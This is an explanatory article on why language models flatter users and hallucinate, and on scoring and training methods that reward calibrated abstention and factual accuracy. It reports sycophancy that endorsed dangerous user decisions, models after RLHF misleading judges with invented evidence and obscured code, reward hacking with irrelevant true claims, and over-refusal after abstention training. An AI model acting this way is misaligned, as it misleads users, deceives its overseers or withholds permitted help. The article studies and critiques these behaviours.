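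They then looked for the cause in Anthropic's preference data, where agreement with the user's views was one of the features that best predicted which answer a rater preferred. In a further test on common misconceptions, the reward model behind Claude 2 preferred an answer that endorsed the user's misconception to a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction with a good explanation, but for the hardest misconceptions it chose the sycophantic answer almost half the time. Human raters also sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a true one.

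Sycophancy also has sources other than ratings. Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2023 that PaLM models became more sycophantic on questions of opinion as they grew larger and after instruction tuning, which involves no ratings. Models may also learn sycophancy from demonstrations in which a cooperative assistant goes along with the user.

The best-known failure was an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. Within days, users were posting examples of the model giving extravagant praise and supporting dangerous decisions, including congratulating someone who reported stopping psychiatric medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May, the company blamed an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which it said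 had weakened the influence of the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI had released the update despite concerns from some internal testers.

Users who rate an answer with this kind of click asked the question because they didn't know the answer, so their ratings can show whether they were pleased, and sometimes whether the advice worked, but seldom whether a statement was true.

### How much sycophancy remains

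A sycophancy rate can include cases where the model corrected a wrong answer. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini changed their answers to suit the user in 58% of cases on questions about mathematics and medicine. That total includes changes from a wrong answer to a right one, in about 44% of cases, and from a right answer to a wrong one, in about 15%. Only the second figure measures damage to correctness. *BrokenMath* (2025) avoids this problem by asking models to prove false mathematical statements. The best model it tested treated the false statement as true 29% of the time.

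Developers report progress since then. Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored 70% to 85% lower than its predecessor on sycophancy and on encouraging users' delusions. The company measured this itself, and a relative drop doesn't show how often the newer model still does either.

Research from 2026 suggests that the remaining sycophancy depends on how people use the assistant. A study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that features that adapt an assistant to one person over repeated sessions can make it more sycophantic in emotional and personal matters, which single-question tests would miss. Ye and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts, who broadly agreed that sycophancy is serious but disagreed about which behaviours count. Without an agreed measure, figures from different developers are hard to compare.

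### Convincing the rater

In the worked example, raters caught 40% of false answers throughout training. In practice, training can lower that rate, because a model can get more reward by making its errors harder to notice.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They had people judge answers from before and after RLHF on two tasks with known solutions, answering questions about a long passage and solving programming problems. The judges had between 3 and 10 minutes for each answer. RLHF made the judges more likely to accept an answer but did not make the answers more accurate. The share of wrong answers they judged correct rose by 24 percentage points on the passage questions and by 18 on the programming problems.

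After training, when the model was wrong on the reading task, it picked out or invented supporting evidence and argued consistently for the wrong conclusion. On the programming task, it wrote incorrect code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests a person would try. The model learned to give these wrong answers because they earned more reward than other wrong answers, although nobody had trained it to deceive.

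If the raters in the worked example lost 24 percentage points in the same way, they would catch 16% of false answers instead of 40%, and the guess would win 89% of comparisons instead of 72%. The experiment used two difficult tasks and judges who had little time, so the effect may differ in size for ordinary questions or for a developer with better checks. The result is still more worrying than the evidence on tone, because the experiment compares a model with its own earlier version and checks the answers against known solutions.

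### Better raters and better tools

Hosking and colleagues suggest paying for a selected pool of trained raters, or combining several opinions on each answer. In their own checks, they found errors that crowd workers missed, which gives the idea some support. But they did not train a model on the more careful ratings, so the benefit to a finished assistant is a reasonable guess. Raters also have to be selected for the right skill. OpenAI screened InstructGPT's contractors mainly on how well they recognised and handled sensitive material, which gives little indication of whether they could catch a false date.

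Software can help raters find mistakes. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to write critiques of summaries, and people who read the critiques found about 50% more flaws. If this carried over to factual questions, it would raise a 40% catch rate to 60%. In the worked example, that would cut the reward for guessing by two thirds.

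*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) later applied the approach to code written by ChatGPT. For naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The critic also reported bugs that did not exist, though people working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone. A critic may be least useful for obscure facts, because a model without information about a scientist's university can't detect that another model has named the wrong one. For those facts, raters need search and documents, or the developer can use an automatic fact-check as the reward.

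### Replacing raters with written principles

Another approach is to have a language model compare the answers, guided by written principles. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced this at Anthropic as *Constitutional AI*. They used the model's judgements to train for harmlessness and human ratings to train for helpfulness, so the experiment did not test whether principles make a model more accurate. Anthropic does address honesty in its current constitution for Claude, asking the model to be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic".

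A model used as a judge can favour style, as human raters do. In the Llama 3 comparison described earlier, GPT-4o had only general instructions and strongly preferred the model that was worse at mathematics. More specific instructions can help. When Sharma and colleagues put an explicit request for truthful answers before a reward model's input, the model picked fewer sycophantic answers from the same set of candidates, so it could evidently detect some of the sycophancy it had been rewarding.

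Developers can also correct a particular bias directly. Wei and colleagues wrote synthetic examples in which the truth of a claim did not depend on the user's opinion. Brief tuning on these examples reduced sycophancy on new prompts without lowering scores on general tests. Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026) analysed mathematically how RLHF amplifies a bias in the preference data, and derived a penalty that subtracts the unearned reward for agreeing. Both methods require the developer to know about the bias in advance.

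Even a rater who could check every fact would not know whether the model had recalled a correct answer or guessed it. Both get the same reward, so even perfectly accurate ratings reinforce guessing whenever a guess is right.

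## Teaching a model to say that it does not know

A model that declines only when it would have been wrong needs some internal sign of which answers are likely to be wrong. In base models, the probabilities they assign to their answers are a fairly good sign. Tuning tends to distort those probabilities, and it often rewards the model for answering even when it is unsure.

### Measuring confidence

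A calibration plot compares a model's confidence with its accuracy. Researchers sort the model's answers into groups by confidence, such as 50–60% and 60–70%, and plot the share of right answers in each group against the group's average confidence. The points lie on the diagonal if the model is perfectly calibrated. Points below the diagonal mean the model is overconfident.

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the plot to a single number, the average distance from the diagonal:

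$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

Here b is a group, n_b is the number of answers in it, and N is the total number of answers. Suppose a model gives 50 answers with 90% confidence and gets 70% right, and another 50 with 60% confidence and gets 50% right. The gaps are 20 and 10 points, so the ECE is 0.15.

A low ECE doesn't make a model reliable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could answer every question falsely and still have an ECE of zero, if it attached 0% confidence to each answer. A model that gets half its answers right and always reports 50% confidence is also perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone pick out the right answers. For deciding when to decline, it matters more whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure of this is the AUC, the chance that a randomly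 chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

### GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning

The best-known calibration plots come from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, and Kalai and colleagues reproduce them in their preprint. In these plots, confidence is the probability the model gave to the answer A, B, C or D. After reinforcement learning, the points moved away from the diagonal, where confidence equals accuracy.

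A small calculation shows why training on rewards can have this effect. Suppose that, given everything the model has learned, answer A is 60% likely to be right and answer B is 40% likely. If the model gives A a probability of a, its average loss in text prediction is −0.6 log a − 0.4 log(1 − a), which is lowest when a is 0.6. If it instead earns one point for each right answer, its average reward is 0.6a + 0.4(1 − a), which is highest when a is 1. Text prediction therefore trains the model to match A's probability to its chance of being right, while the reward trains it to choose A every time. The plots alone can't establish that this happened to GPT-4, but the calculation shows that a model can lose its calibration without losing any knowledge.

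### Asking a model to judge its own answer

Another way to measure confidence is to have the model check its answer after giving it. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) studied this at Anthropic in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. The model first proposes an answer. A second prompt then shows it the question and the answer and asks whether the answer is true. The probability of "True" as the next token, compared with "False", is called P(True):

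$$P(\text{True}) = \sigma(\ell_{\text{True}} - \ell_{\text{False}})$$

The two ℓ values are the model's raw scores for the two tokens, and σ is the same function that RLHF uses to turn a difference in rewards into a probability. Kalai and colleagues cite this research, along with the GPT-4 plots, as evidence that pretrained models are calibrated.

Newer tuned models still have a useful signal of this kind, but its probabilities need rescaling. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, measured P(True) for Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on short factual questions from a test called TriviaQA. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% would score 0.25. Qwen's raw P(True)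 did worse than that, scoring 0.314, but its AUC was 0.779, which means it usually ranked right answers above wrong ones. When the researchers rescaled the P(True) values with two numbers fitted on 500 other questions, the Brier score fell to 0.189 and the ranking stayed the same. The ranking was less reliable on NQ-Open, a second set of questions, where the AUC was 0.648.

Confidence that a model states in words seems to be less dependable. A study by Xiong and colleagues, cited by Terven and colleagues, found that models often overstate their confidence, and that changing how they are asked for it helps unevenly. According to Kalai and colleagues, most models in mid-2025 had calibration errors above 70% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions, and none had reached 30% accuracy. Calibration errors that large, at such low accuracy, mean that those models were highly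 confident in many wrong answers. Because the questions are so difficult, these errors shouldn't be taken as typical of everyday questions.

### Why guessing wins under ordinary marking

Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, even for a model that can judge its own uncertainty perfectly. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a model that is right with probability p scores an average of p points by answering and none by declining. Guessing therefore scores better whenever p is above zero, even for an unknown birthday, where p is only 1/365.

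Their formal version holds whatever probability the model assigns to each answer being right, as long as the list of possible answers is finite and includes at least one right answer. These probabilities then add up to at least 1, so some answer has a chance above zero of being right, and declining is never the best choice.

Nine of the ten leaderboard tests that Kalai and colleagues reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users on a scale from 1 to 10. The grading instructions assign 3 or 4 to replies that don't help solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to fair replies with faults such as hallucinations. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

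A comparison of two OpenAI models shows what this does to a ranking. The researchers ran both on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, first with just the question and then with an instruction that only right answers count, so the model should always guess:

| Model and instructions | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
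| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When the prompt contains only the question, o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini for accuracy, although it makes nearly four times as many errors. Deducting as little as a tenth of a point for each wrong answer would put GPT-5-mini ahead.

The last row also suggests that GPT-5-mini was good at declining questions it would probably have got wrong, although ordinary marking counted this against it. When told to guess, it answered about another 62% of the test, but the share it got right rose by only 5.8 percentage points. Fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave without being told to guess.

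### Setting a price on wrong answers

The standard remedy is to subtract points for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L. A model that is right with probability p then expects

$$p - (1-p)L$$

from answering. This is above zero when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, set L/(1 + L) equal to t and solve for the penalty:

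$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

For a model that is 60% sure of its answer, the penalties work out as follows:

| Confidence threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary marking) | 0 | +0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Decline |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Decline |

(The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but this is a slip. Their own formula gives 3, as in the later *Nature* article. A penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two thirds.)

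A test can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving partial credit for declining. If a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0.75 and a wrong answer earns 0, a model that is 60% sure has an expected score of 0.6 if it answers, so it does better by declining.

Some national exams in India penalise wrong answers, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues propose also stating the penalty in the question itself, as exam instructions do, which they call an open rubric. If the penalty is hidden, the ranking of a model that often declines to answer and one that usually guesses depends on the size of the penalty. There is no obvious right size, because some errors do more harm than others. Inventing a weight limit for a lift, for example, does more harm than inventing a meaning for an acronym. If the question states the penalty, the same model can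 do well at every setting by answering only when its confidence exceeds the threshold set by that penalty. The researchers call this ability behavioural calibration. It can be tested by counting right, wrong and declined answers at several thresholds, without asking the model to report its confidence as a percentage.

### The open-rubric experiment

In the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would make a known remedy for hallucination look worthwhile. They ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA in February 2026. The remedy was a consistency check in which the model answered each question twice, then checked whether its answers agreed. If they did, it returned the first answer. Otherwise, it declined to answer.

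With no rubric in the question, the check had these effects (the wrong and declined shares come from subtracting the published scores, so they are accurate to about a point):

| Model | Right, plain | Wrong, plain | Declined, plain | Right, checked | Wrong, checked | Declined, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
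| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors for the first three models and a third for Claude. It also lowered accuracy for all four, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject it.

The researchers then added the rubric to every question and repeated the test. The scores below are average points per question:

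| Model | No penalty, plain | No penalty, checked | Penalty of 1, plain | Penalty of 1, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The checked version now did better in every comparison, including those with penalties of 3 and 9. At zero penalty, declining to answer can't help, so the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead. The small gain in accuracy there is less impressive than it looks, because it comes from having a second try, which also takes more computation.

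The models responded to the stated penalty, but not enough. In all but one case they declined more often as the threshold rose, and with a penalty of 1, GPT-5 scored 0.18 when the question mentioned the penalty and 0.05 when it didn't. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by declining every question.

### Training on the model's own errors

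Unlike prompts and checks, R-Tuning changes the model itself. It is a form of supervised fine-tuning that tries to teach the model to recognize what it doesn't know. Developers ask the model the training questions and compare its answers with the reference answers. They then build examples that express certainty where the model was right and uncertainty where it was wrong, and fine-tune the model on them. Annotators can't see what a model knows, so the labels are based on the model's own results.

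Those labels are only approximate. On multiple-choice questions with four options, a model that knows nothing would get about a quarter right by guessing, and each lucky guess would become an example of justified confidence. Asking each question several times would reduce this problem for open-ended questions, but it would not expose a popular misconception, which the model may repeat every time.

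*Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) had earlier shown that fine-tuning can teach a model to state useful probabilities. Terven and colleagues note that a model trained with R-Tuning was also used to score a separate model's answers. Learning about uncertainty therefore need not mean changing the model that answers.

### Rewarding honest percentages

Reinforcement learning can reward the confidence a model states as well as its answer. Damani and colleagues (2025) do this in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, with a method called RLCR. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

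$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

The subtracted part is the Brier score for that answer. For an answer that is right with probability p, the average reward is

$$p - \big[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\big] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. A model with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if it reports 60% confidence, but only 0.20 if it reports 100%. The p² term also rewards the model for finding the most likely answer. If the reward were only the negative Brier score, the model could earn the maximum by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence.

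Damani and colleagues reported better calibration than with ordinary reinforcement learning, without a loss of accuracy. But this reward doesn't teach a model to decline. A model asked for a birthday it doesn't know still does best by giving a date, with a confidence of about 0.3%. An application can hide answers whose confidence is below some threshold. Otherwise readers have to judge how far to trust each answer, and Kalai and colleagues worry about users who ignore low-confidence warnings. They also note that an assistant would sound unnatural if it said it was 1/365 certain of a date.

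### Three rewards instead of two

TruthRL, another method from 2025, gives separate rewards for right answers, wrong answers and declining. In the basic version, the reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than declining when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right.

The effect on training is easiest to see in the advantages (reward minus group average) of several attempts at one question. Suppose the model makes eight attempts, of which two are right, five are wrong and one declines:

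| Reward scheme | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 1, everything else 0 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Right 1, declined 0, wrong −1 | +1.375 | −0.625 | +0.375 |

The two-way reward discourages declining exactly as much as answering falsely, while the three-way reward encourages declining because this model is usually wrong about the question. If five attempts had been right and two wrong, the three-way reward would have given declining an advantage of −0.375 and discouraged it.

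This works only if the model sometimes declines to answer during training. If the model answers in all eight attempts, raising the penalty for errors can't teach it to decline, because there is no example of declining to reinforce. This happens in practice with models that earlier tuning has taught to answer everything. Terven and colleagues report that Jha and colleagues also found limits on how well training explores declining in open-ended tasks.

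### A comparison from October 2026

Terven and colleagues compared two ways of teaching Qwen3-14B to decline to answer. Each prompt included a confidence threshold t. A right answer earned 1 − t points, a wrong one lost t, and "IDK" earned zero. This creates the same incentive as giving 1 point for a right answer and deducting t/(1 − t) for a wrong one, because it only multiplies every score by 1 − t.

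The first approach was reinforcement learning on the model's own answers. The second left the original model unchanged and trained a selector, a small add-on, to decide which answers to show. The model wrote four answers to each of 2,000 questions, and the selector learned to predict which of these 8,000 answers matched the reference. The system then showed an answer only if the selector's rescaled estimate exceeded the threshold.

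They tested everything at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, which the reinforcement learning had not used, and averaged the results:

| Method | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: wrong among answers | TriviaQA: score | NQ-Open: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | −0.279 |
| Best reinforcement-learning version | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 | −0.023 |
| Filter using rescaled P(True) | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 | −0.031 |
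| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.043 | −0.012 |
| Decline everything | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the P(True) filter, and a smaller share of its answers were wrong. Its AUC was 0.852, compared with 0.779 for P(True), an improvement that rescaling P(True) could not have produced. The selector's three training runs took under two hours in total, while the twelve reinforcement-learning runs took nearly 24 hours.

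Reinforcement learning made the original model far more cautious, but Terven and colleagues couldn't establish which features of the training helped. They compared larger groups of attempts with smaller ones, one threshold per question with several, and rewards that followed the stated threshold with rewards that didn't. Results varied between runs, and none of the differences was statistically clear. The threshold stated in the prompt also had little effect on the models. Raising it from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced the share of questions answered by the version in the table by only about two percentage points.

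An earlier phase of the study gives more direct evidence that the reward matters. One copy of Qwen3-14B was trained with a penalty for errors and another with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards. On TriviaQA, the first scored +0.034 and the second −0.133. Training with the penalty also produced higher scores on NQ-Open, and on both tests for two smaller models. This is good evidence that right-or-wrong rewards train models to guess, although the final scoring also penalised errors, which favoured the models trained with a penalty.

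Automatic marking made all the models look somewhat worse than they were. In a check of 150 responses, 40 that the program had marked wrong were right, usually because the reference list lacked an acceptable wording. Terven and colleagues did not choose the 150 at random, so the check doesn't give an overall error rate. Correcting the 40 marks barely changed the selector's advantage on TriviaQA.

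### Declining too much

A model over-refuses when it declines questions it would have answered correctly. This loss is easy to miss if a report gives only the error rate among the questions the model answered. On TriviaQA, reinforcement learning reduced the Qwen model's wrong answers from about 34% of all questions to about 6%, but it also reduced right answers from about 45% to 22%. The trained model is better only if a wrong answer does at least 0.85 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

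The P(True) filter withheld even more answers at the higher threshold. With t at 0.85, it answered only two of the 2,000 TriviaQA questions. Both answers were correct, but an error rate of zero means very little when the system answers so few questions.

Confidence learned on one kind of question may also fail on another. Terven and colleagues fitted the selector on TriviaQA and then used it unchanged on NQ-Open. At a threshold of 0.65, at least 65% of the answers it released should have been right, but by automatic marking only 54% were. Every method in the table scored below zero on NQ-Open, so declining every question would have scored higher. With the corrected marks, the selector's score was too close to zero to tell whether it did better or worse than declining every question.

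Training a model on examples of declining can make it generally reluctant to answer, even when it is not missing any facts. The model tuned with Recall Rewrite, for instance, declined requests for creative writing. A test of factual questions would not reveal this reluctance, so developers need to count the right answers lost and the ordinary requests refused as well as the errors prevented.

### How much of the problem is grading?

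Kalai and colleagues' argument about marking is hard to dispute as mathematics, but it is less clear how much hallucination it explains. In OpenAI's announcement of the preprint, they concede that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. They argue that developers use test scores to choose data, methods and models, and so end up with models that guess. The SimpleQA experiment shows that one remedy would look worse if models were judged by accuracy. It doesn't show that developers have rejected remedies for this reason, or that new leaderboards would change what they release.

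GPT-5-mini is some evidence against a strong version of the account. OpenAI released it when the major leaderboards still gave no credit for declining to answer, yet it declined most SimpleQA questions. Claude Opus 4.5 declined about a third. Developers are evidently willing to accept a lower accuracy score when they care about errors. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 also gives a "net score" that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so at least one developer has begun to publish a measure that penalizes errors.

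The open-rubric results suggest that poor incentives are only part of the problem. All four models were told the penalty for an error and still answered too often when it was high. Kalai and colleagues could reply that years of right-or-wrong marking had trained the models to do so, and the reward comparison by Terven and colleagues gives this some support. But better rewards alone didn't give Qwen reliable judgement on a new set of questions. Demonstrations full of unfamiliar facts and human raters who dislike refusals also push models towards guessing, and a new leaderboard wouldn't change either.

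Tests with an open rubric differ from ordinary use, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. People rarely tell an assistant how sure it must be before answering. A model might learn to be careful when a question mentions penalties and keep guessing when it doesn't. Tests without a stated rubric could measure whether a model answers a question about a drug dose more cautiously than one about an acronym, but someone would first have to decide how bad each error is.

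Sorting replies into right, wrong and declined is also a simplification. A good reply to an uncertain question may give a range, leave out a doubtful detail, ask what the user meant or offer a guess clearly marked as one. A long answer may contain twenty true claims and one false one. A single penalty for the whole answer doesn't show which claim to drop, so training for long answers needs a way to check each claim separately.

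## Rewarding factual accuracy directly

Human raters miss many false statements, and a reference answer is of little use for judging a long response. Developers can instead check each claim in the response automatically and base the model's reward on the results. In several experiments, this has sharply reduced false claims. But models have also learned to raise their scores without giving more useful answers, and sometimes without giving more accurate ones.

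### Scoring an answer claim by claim

FActScore, the biography measure used in several studies above, has become the usual pattern for such checks:

1. A language model splits the answer into short claims that each contain one fact.
2. Software retrieves passages that may bear on each claim.
3. Another model decides whether the passages support the claim.
4. The score is the number of supported claims S divided by the total number T.

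$$P = \frac{S}{T}$$

If 15 of a biography's 20 claims are supported, it scores 75%. VeriScore, a later method, extracts only verifiable claims and searches the web instead of Wikipedia.

Checking claims by hand is too slow for training. *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that professional fact-checkers take about nine minutes to check one biography, at a cost of roughly $4. Automatic checks are cheaper, but the number of searches and model calls still grows with the number of claims, as *EAVer* (2026) points out.

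Tian and colleagues also tried scoring answers without any documents. They turned each claim into a question, such as "When was the cellist Yo-Yo Ma born?", and had a language model answer it 20 times. If 70% of the answers are 1955 and 30% are 1953, the claim scores 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. For a well-calibrated model, this is the chance that a randomly picked answer is right. A biography that gives 1953 gets the same credit as one that gives 1955, so the score favours subjects on which the model's answers agree. Like R-Tuning, the method would miss popular misconceptions.

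### Turning scores into preferences

Tian and colleagues used these scores to rank answers for DPO. For biographies, they sampled ten answers about each of 288 people and, in each pair of answers about the same person, preferred the one with the higher score. This produced up to 45 pairs per person, or 12,960 in total, without any human ratings.

For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, DPO measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred one:

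$$m = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}, \qquad \text{loss} = -\log\sigma(\beta m)$$

Here π_θ is the model in training, π_ref is the model before DPO, and β controls how strongly training keeps π_θ close to π_ref. The loss falls as m rises.

The main results are for Llama 2 7B, with right and wrong claims counted per answer:

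| Model | Biographies: right | Biographies: wrong | Biographies: share right | Medical: right | Medical: wrong | Medical: share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the same task | 13.5 | 6.5 | 68.7% | 10.7 | 6.2 | 62.7% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 21.4 | 6.3 | 77.4% | 9.6 | 6.7 | 61.9% |
| DPO, Wikipedia scores | 19.3 | 2.8 | 88.0% | 13.3 | 3.0 | 80.9% |
| DPO, confidence scores | 12.7 | 3.7 | 79.7% | 12.8 | 5.2 | 71.0% |
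| Llama 2 Chat plus DPO, Wikipedia scores | 20.0 | 4.4 | 82.1% | 11.9 | 6.2 | 66.7% |

In the abstract, Tian and colleagues report that the error rate was 53% lower than Llama 2 Chat's on biographies and 50% lower on medical questions. The table supports the medical figure. For biographies, however, the share of wrong claims fell from 22.6% to 12.0%, which is a cut of 47%. (The 53% appears to be the part of the error rate that remained.)

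The comparison also favours the new method because it sets models trained for one task against a general assistant. The last row better shows what a developer could expect from adding this training to an existing assistant. In that row, the error rate fell by about a fifth on biographies and an eighth on medical questions. The scores based on the model's own confidence helped, which suggests the model already had some information about which of its claims were doubtful. FLAME later extended factual preference pairs to general instructions, with smaller gains.

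### Correcting the preferences people already gave

Many developers already have large sets of ratings. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to correct them, called F-DPO. If a rater preferred a polished answer that names Sydney as Australia's capital to a plain one that names Canberra, F-DPO marks the Canberra answer as the preferred one before training.

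The researchers started from about 80,000 existing pairs and had GPT-4o-mini label every answer as factual or hallucinated. They also had a model insert plausible errors into correct answers to make more examples. After balancing the types of pair, they had 45,000. F-DPO swaps any pair in which the preferred answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual. It then changes the loss for pairs that differ in factuality:

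$$m_{\text{fact}} = m - \lambda\,\Delta h$$

Δh is 1 if the rejected answer is hallucinated and the chosen one is not, and 0 otherwise. With ordinary DPO, the push from a pair weakens as soon as m rises above zero. With λ set to 100, as in the main experiments, the push stays near full strength when Δh is 1 until m approaches 100. Factual differences therefore continue to affect training long after differences in style would have stopped having much effect.

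Chaduvula and colleagues tested seven models that had already been through instruction tuning. GPT-4o-mini scored their answers from 0 to 10, and a score below 5 counted as a hallucination:

| Model | Before | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
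| Qwen 2 7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |

Ordinary DPO made five of the seven models worse, which fits the evidence that raters often reward style over truth. F-DPO beat ordinary DPO on every model, although Gemma 2 2B was still worse than before training. Most of the gain came from the changed loss. On Qwen 3 8B, swapping pairs alone lowered the rate from 30.2% to 28.0%, while the changed loss alone lowered it to 15.0%.

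The same model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled the training data and judged the results, so a tuned model could have learned to match GPT-4o-mini's judgements, including its mistakes. Chaduvula and colleagues report a correlation of 0.8 between its scores and human ones on a sample. They also tested Qwen 2.5 14B on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, which need no judge. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 58.5%, a real improvement but much less dramatic than a ninefold drop in hallucinations.

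### Scoring answers during training

Answers collected before training go out of date as the model changes. Online reinforcement learning avoids this by having the current model write new answers and scoring them at once, so the scoring has to be fast. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), mostly at Meta, cut the time for VeriScore from about two minutes per answer to under five seconds for *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to reason before answering, with this reward:

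$$R = \frac{S}{T+1} + \lambda\log(1+S) + \mu\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{better than the original answer}]$$

The first term rewards accuracy, the second rewards detail, and the third adds μ if a language model prefers the new answer to one from the original model. The researchers tried different combinations and averaged the results over six sets of questions. A separate judge, GPT-4o, compared the final answers with the original model's:

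| Training | Supported share | Supported claims | Wins against original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| SFT on its most accurate answers | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| SFT, then online: accuracy only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| SFT, then online: accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| SFT, then online: accuracy and preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
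| SFT, then online: all three, little weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| SFT, then online: all three, more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The version with the best factual scores had the lowest win rate because it had learned to add general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. The researchers chose the version rewarded for both accuracy and preference as their main one. It raised the share of supported claims by 23 points, and GPT-4o judged its answers at least as helpful as before.

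Online training had a higher win rate than DPO in this comparison (54.4% against 37.8%), but much of the advantage came from the preference term in its reward, which rewarded helpfulness. The DPO pairs took no account of helpfulness, and when the online reward also left it out, the win rate was 43.5%. The researchers did not have people check the results.

### All or nothing

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, by Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), describes a simpler reward called Binary RAR. A language model compares the whole answer with retrieved web pages. If it finds any contradiction, the reward is 0, and otherwise it is 1. The researchers applied this to Qwen 3 8B, which had already been through full post-training, and compared it with several alternatives:

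| Training | Wrong claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval (helpfulness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| SFT | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| Online, general quality judge | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| Online, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Online, Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

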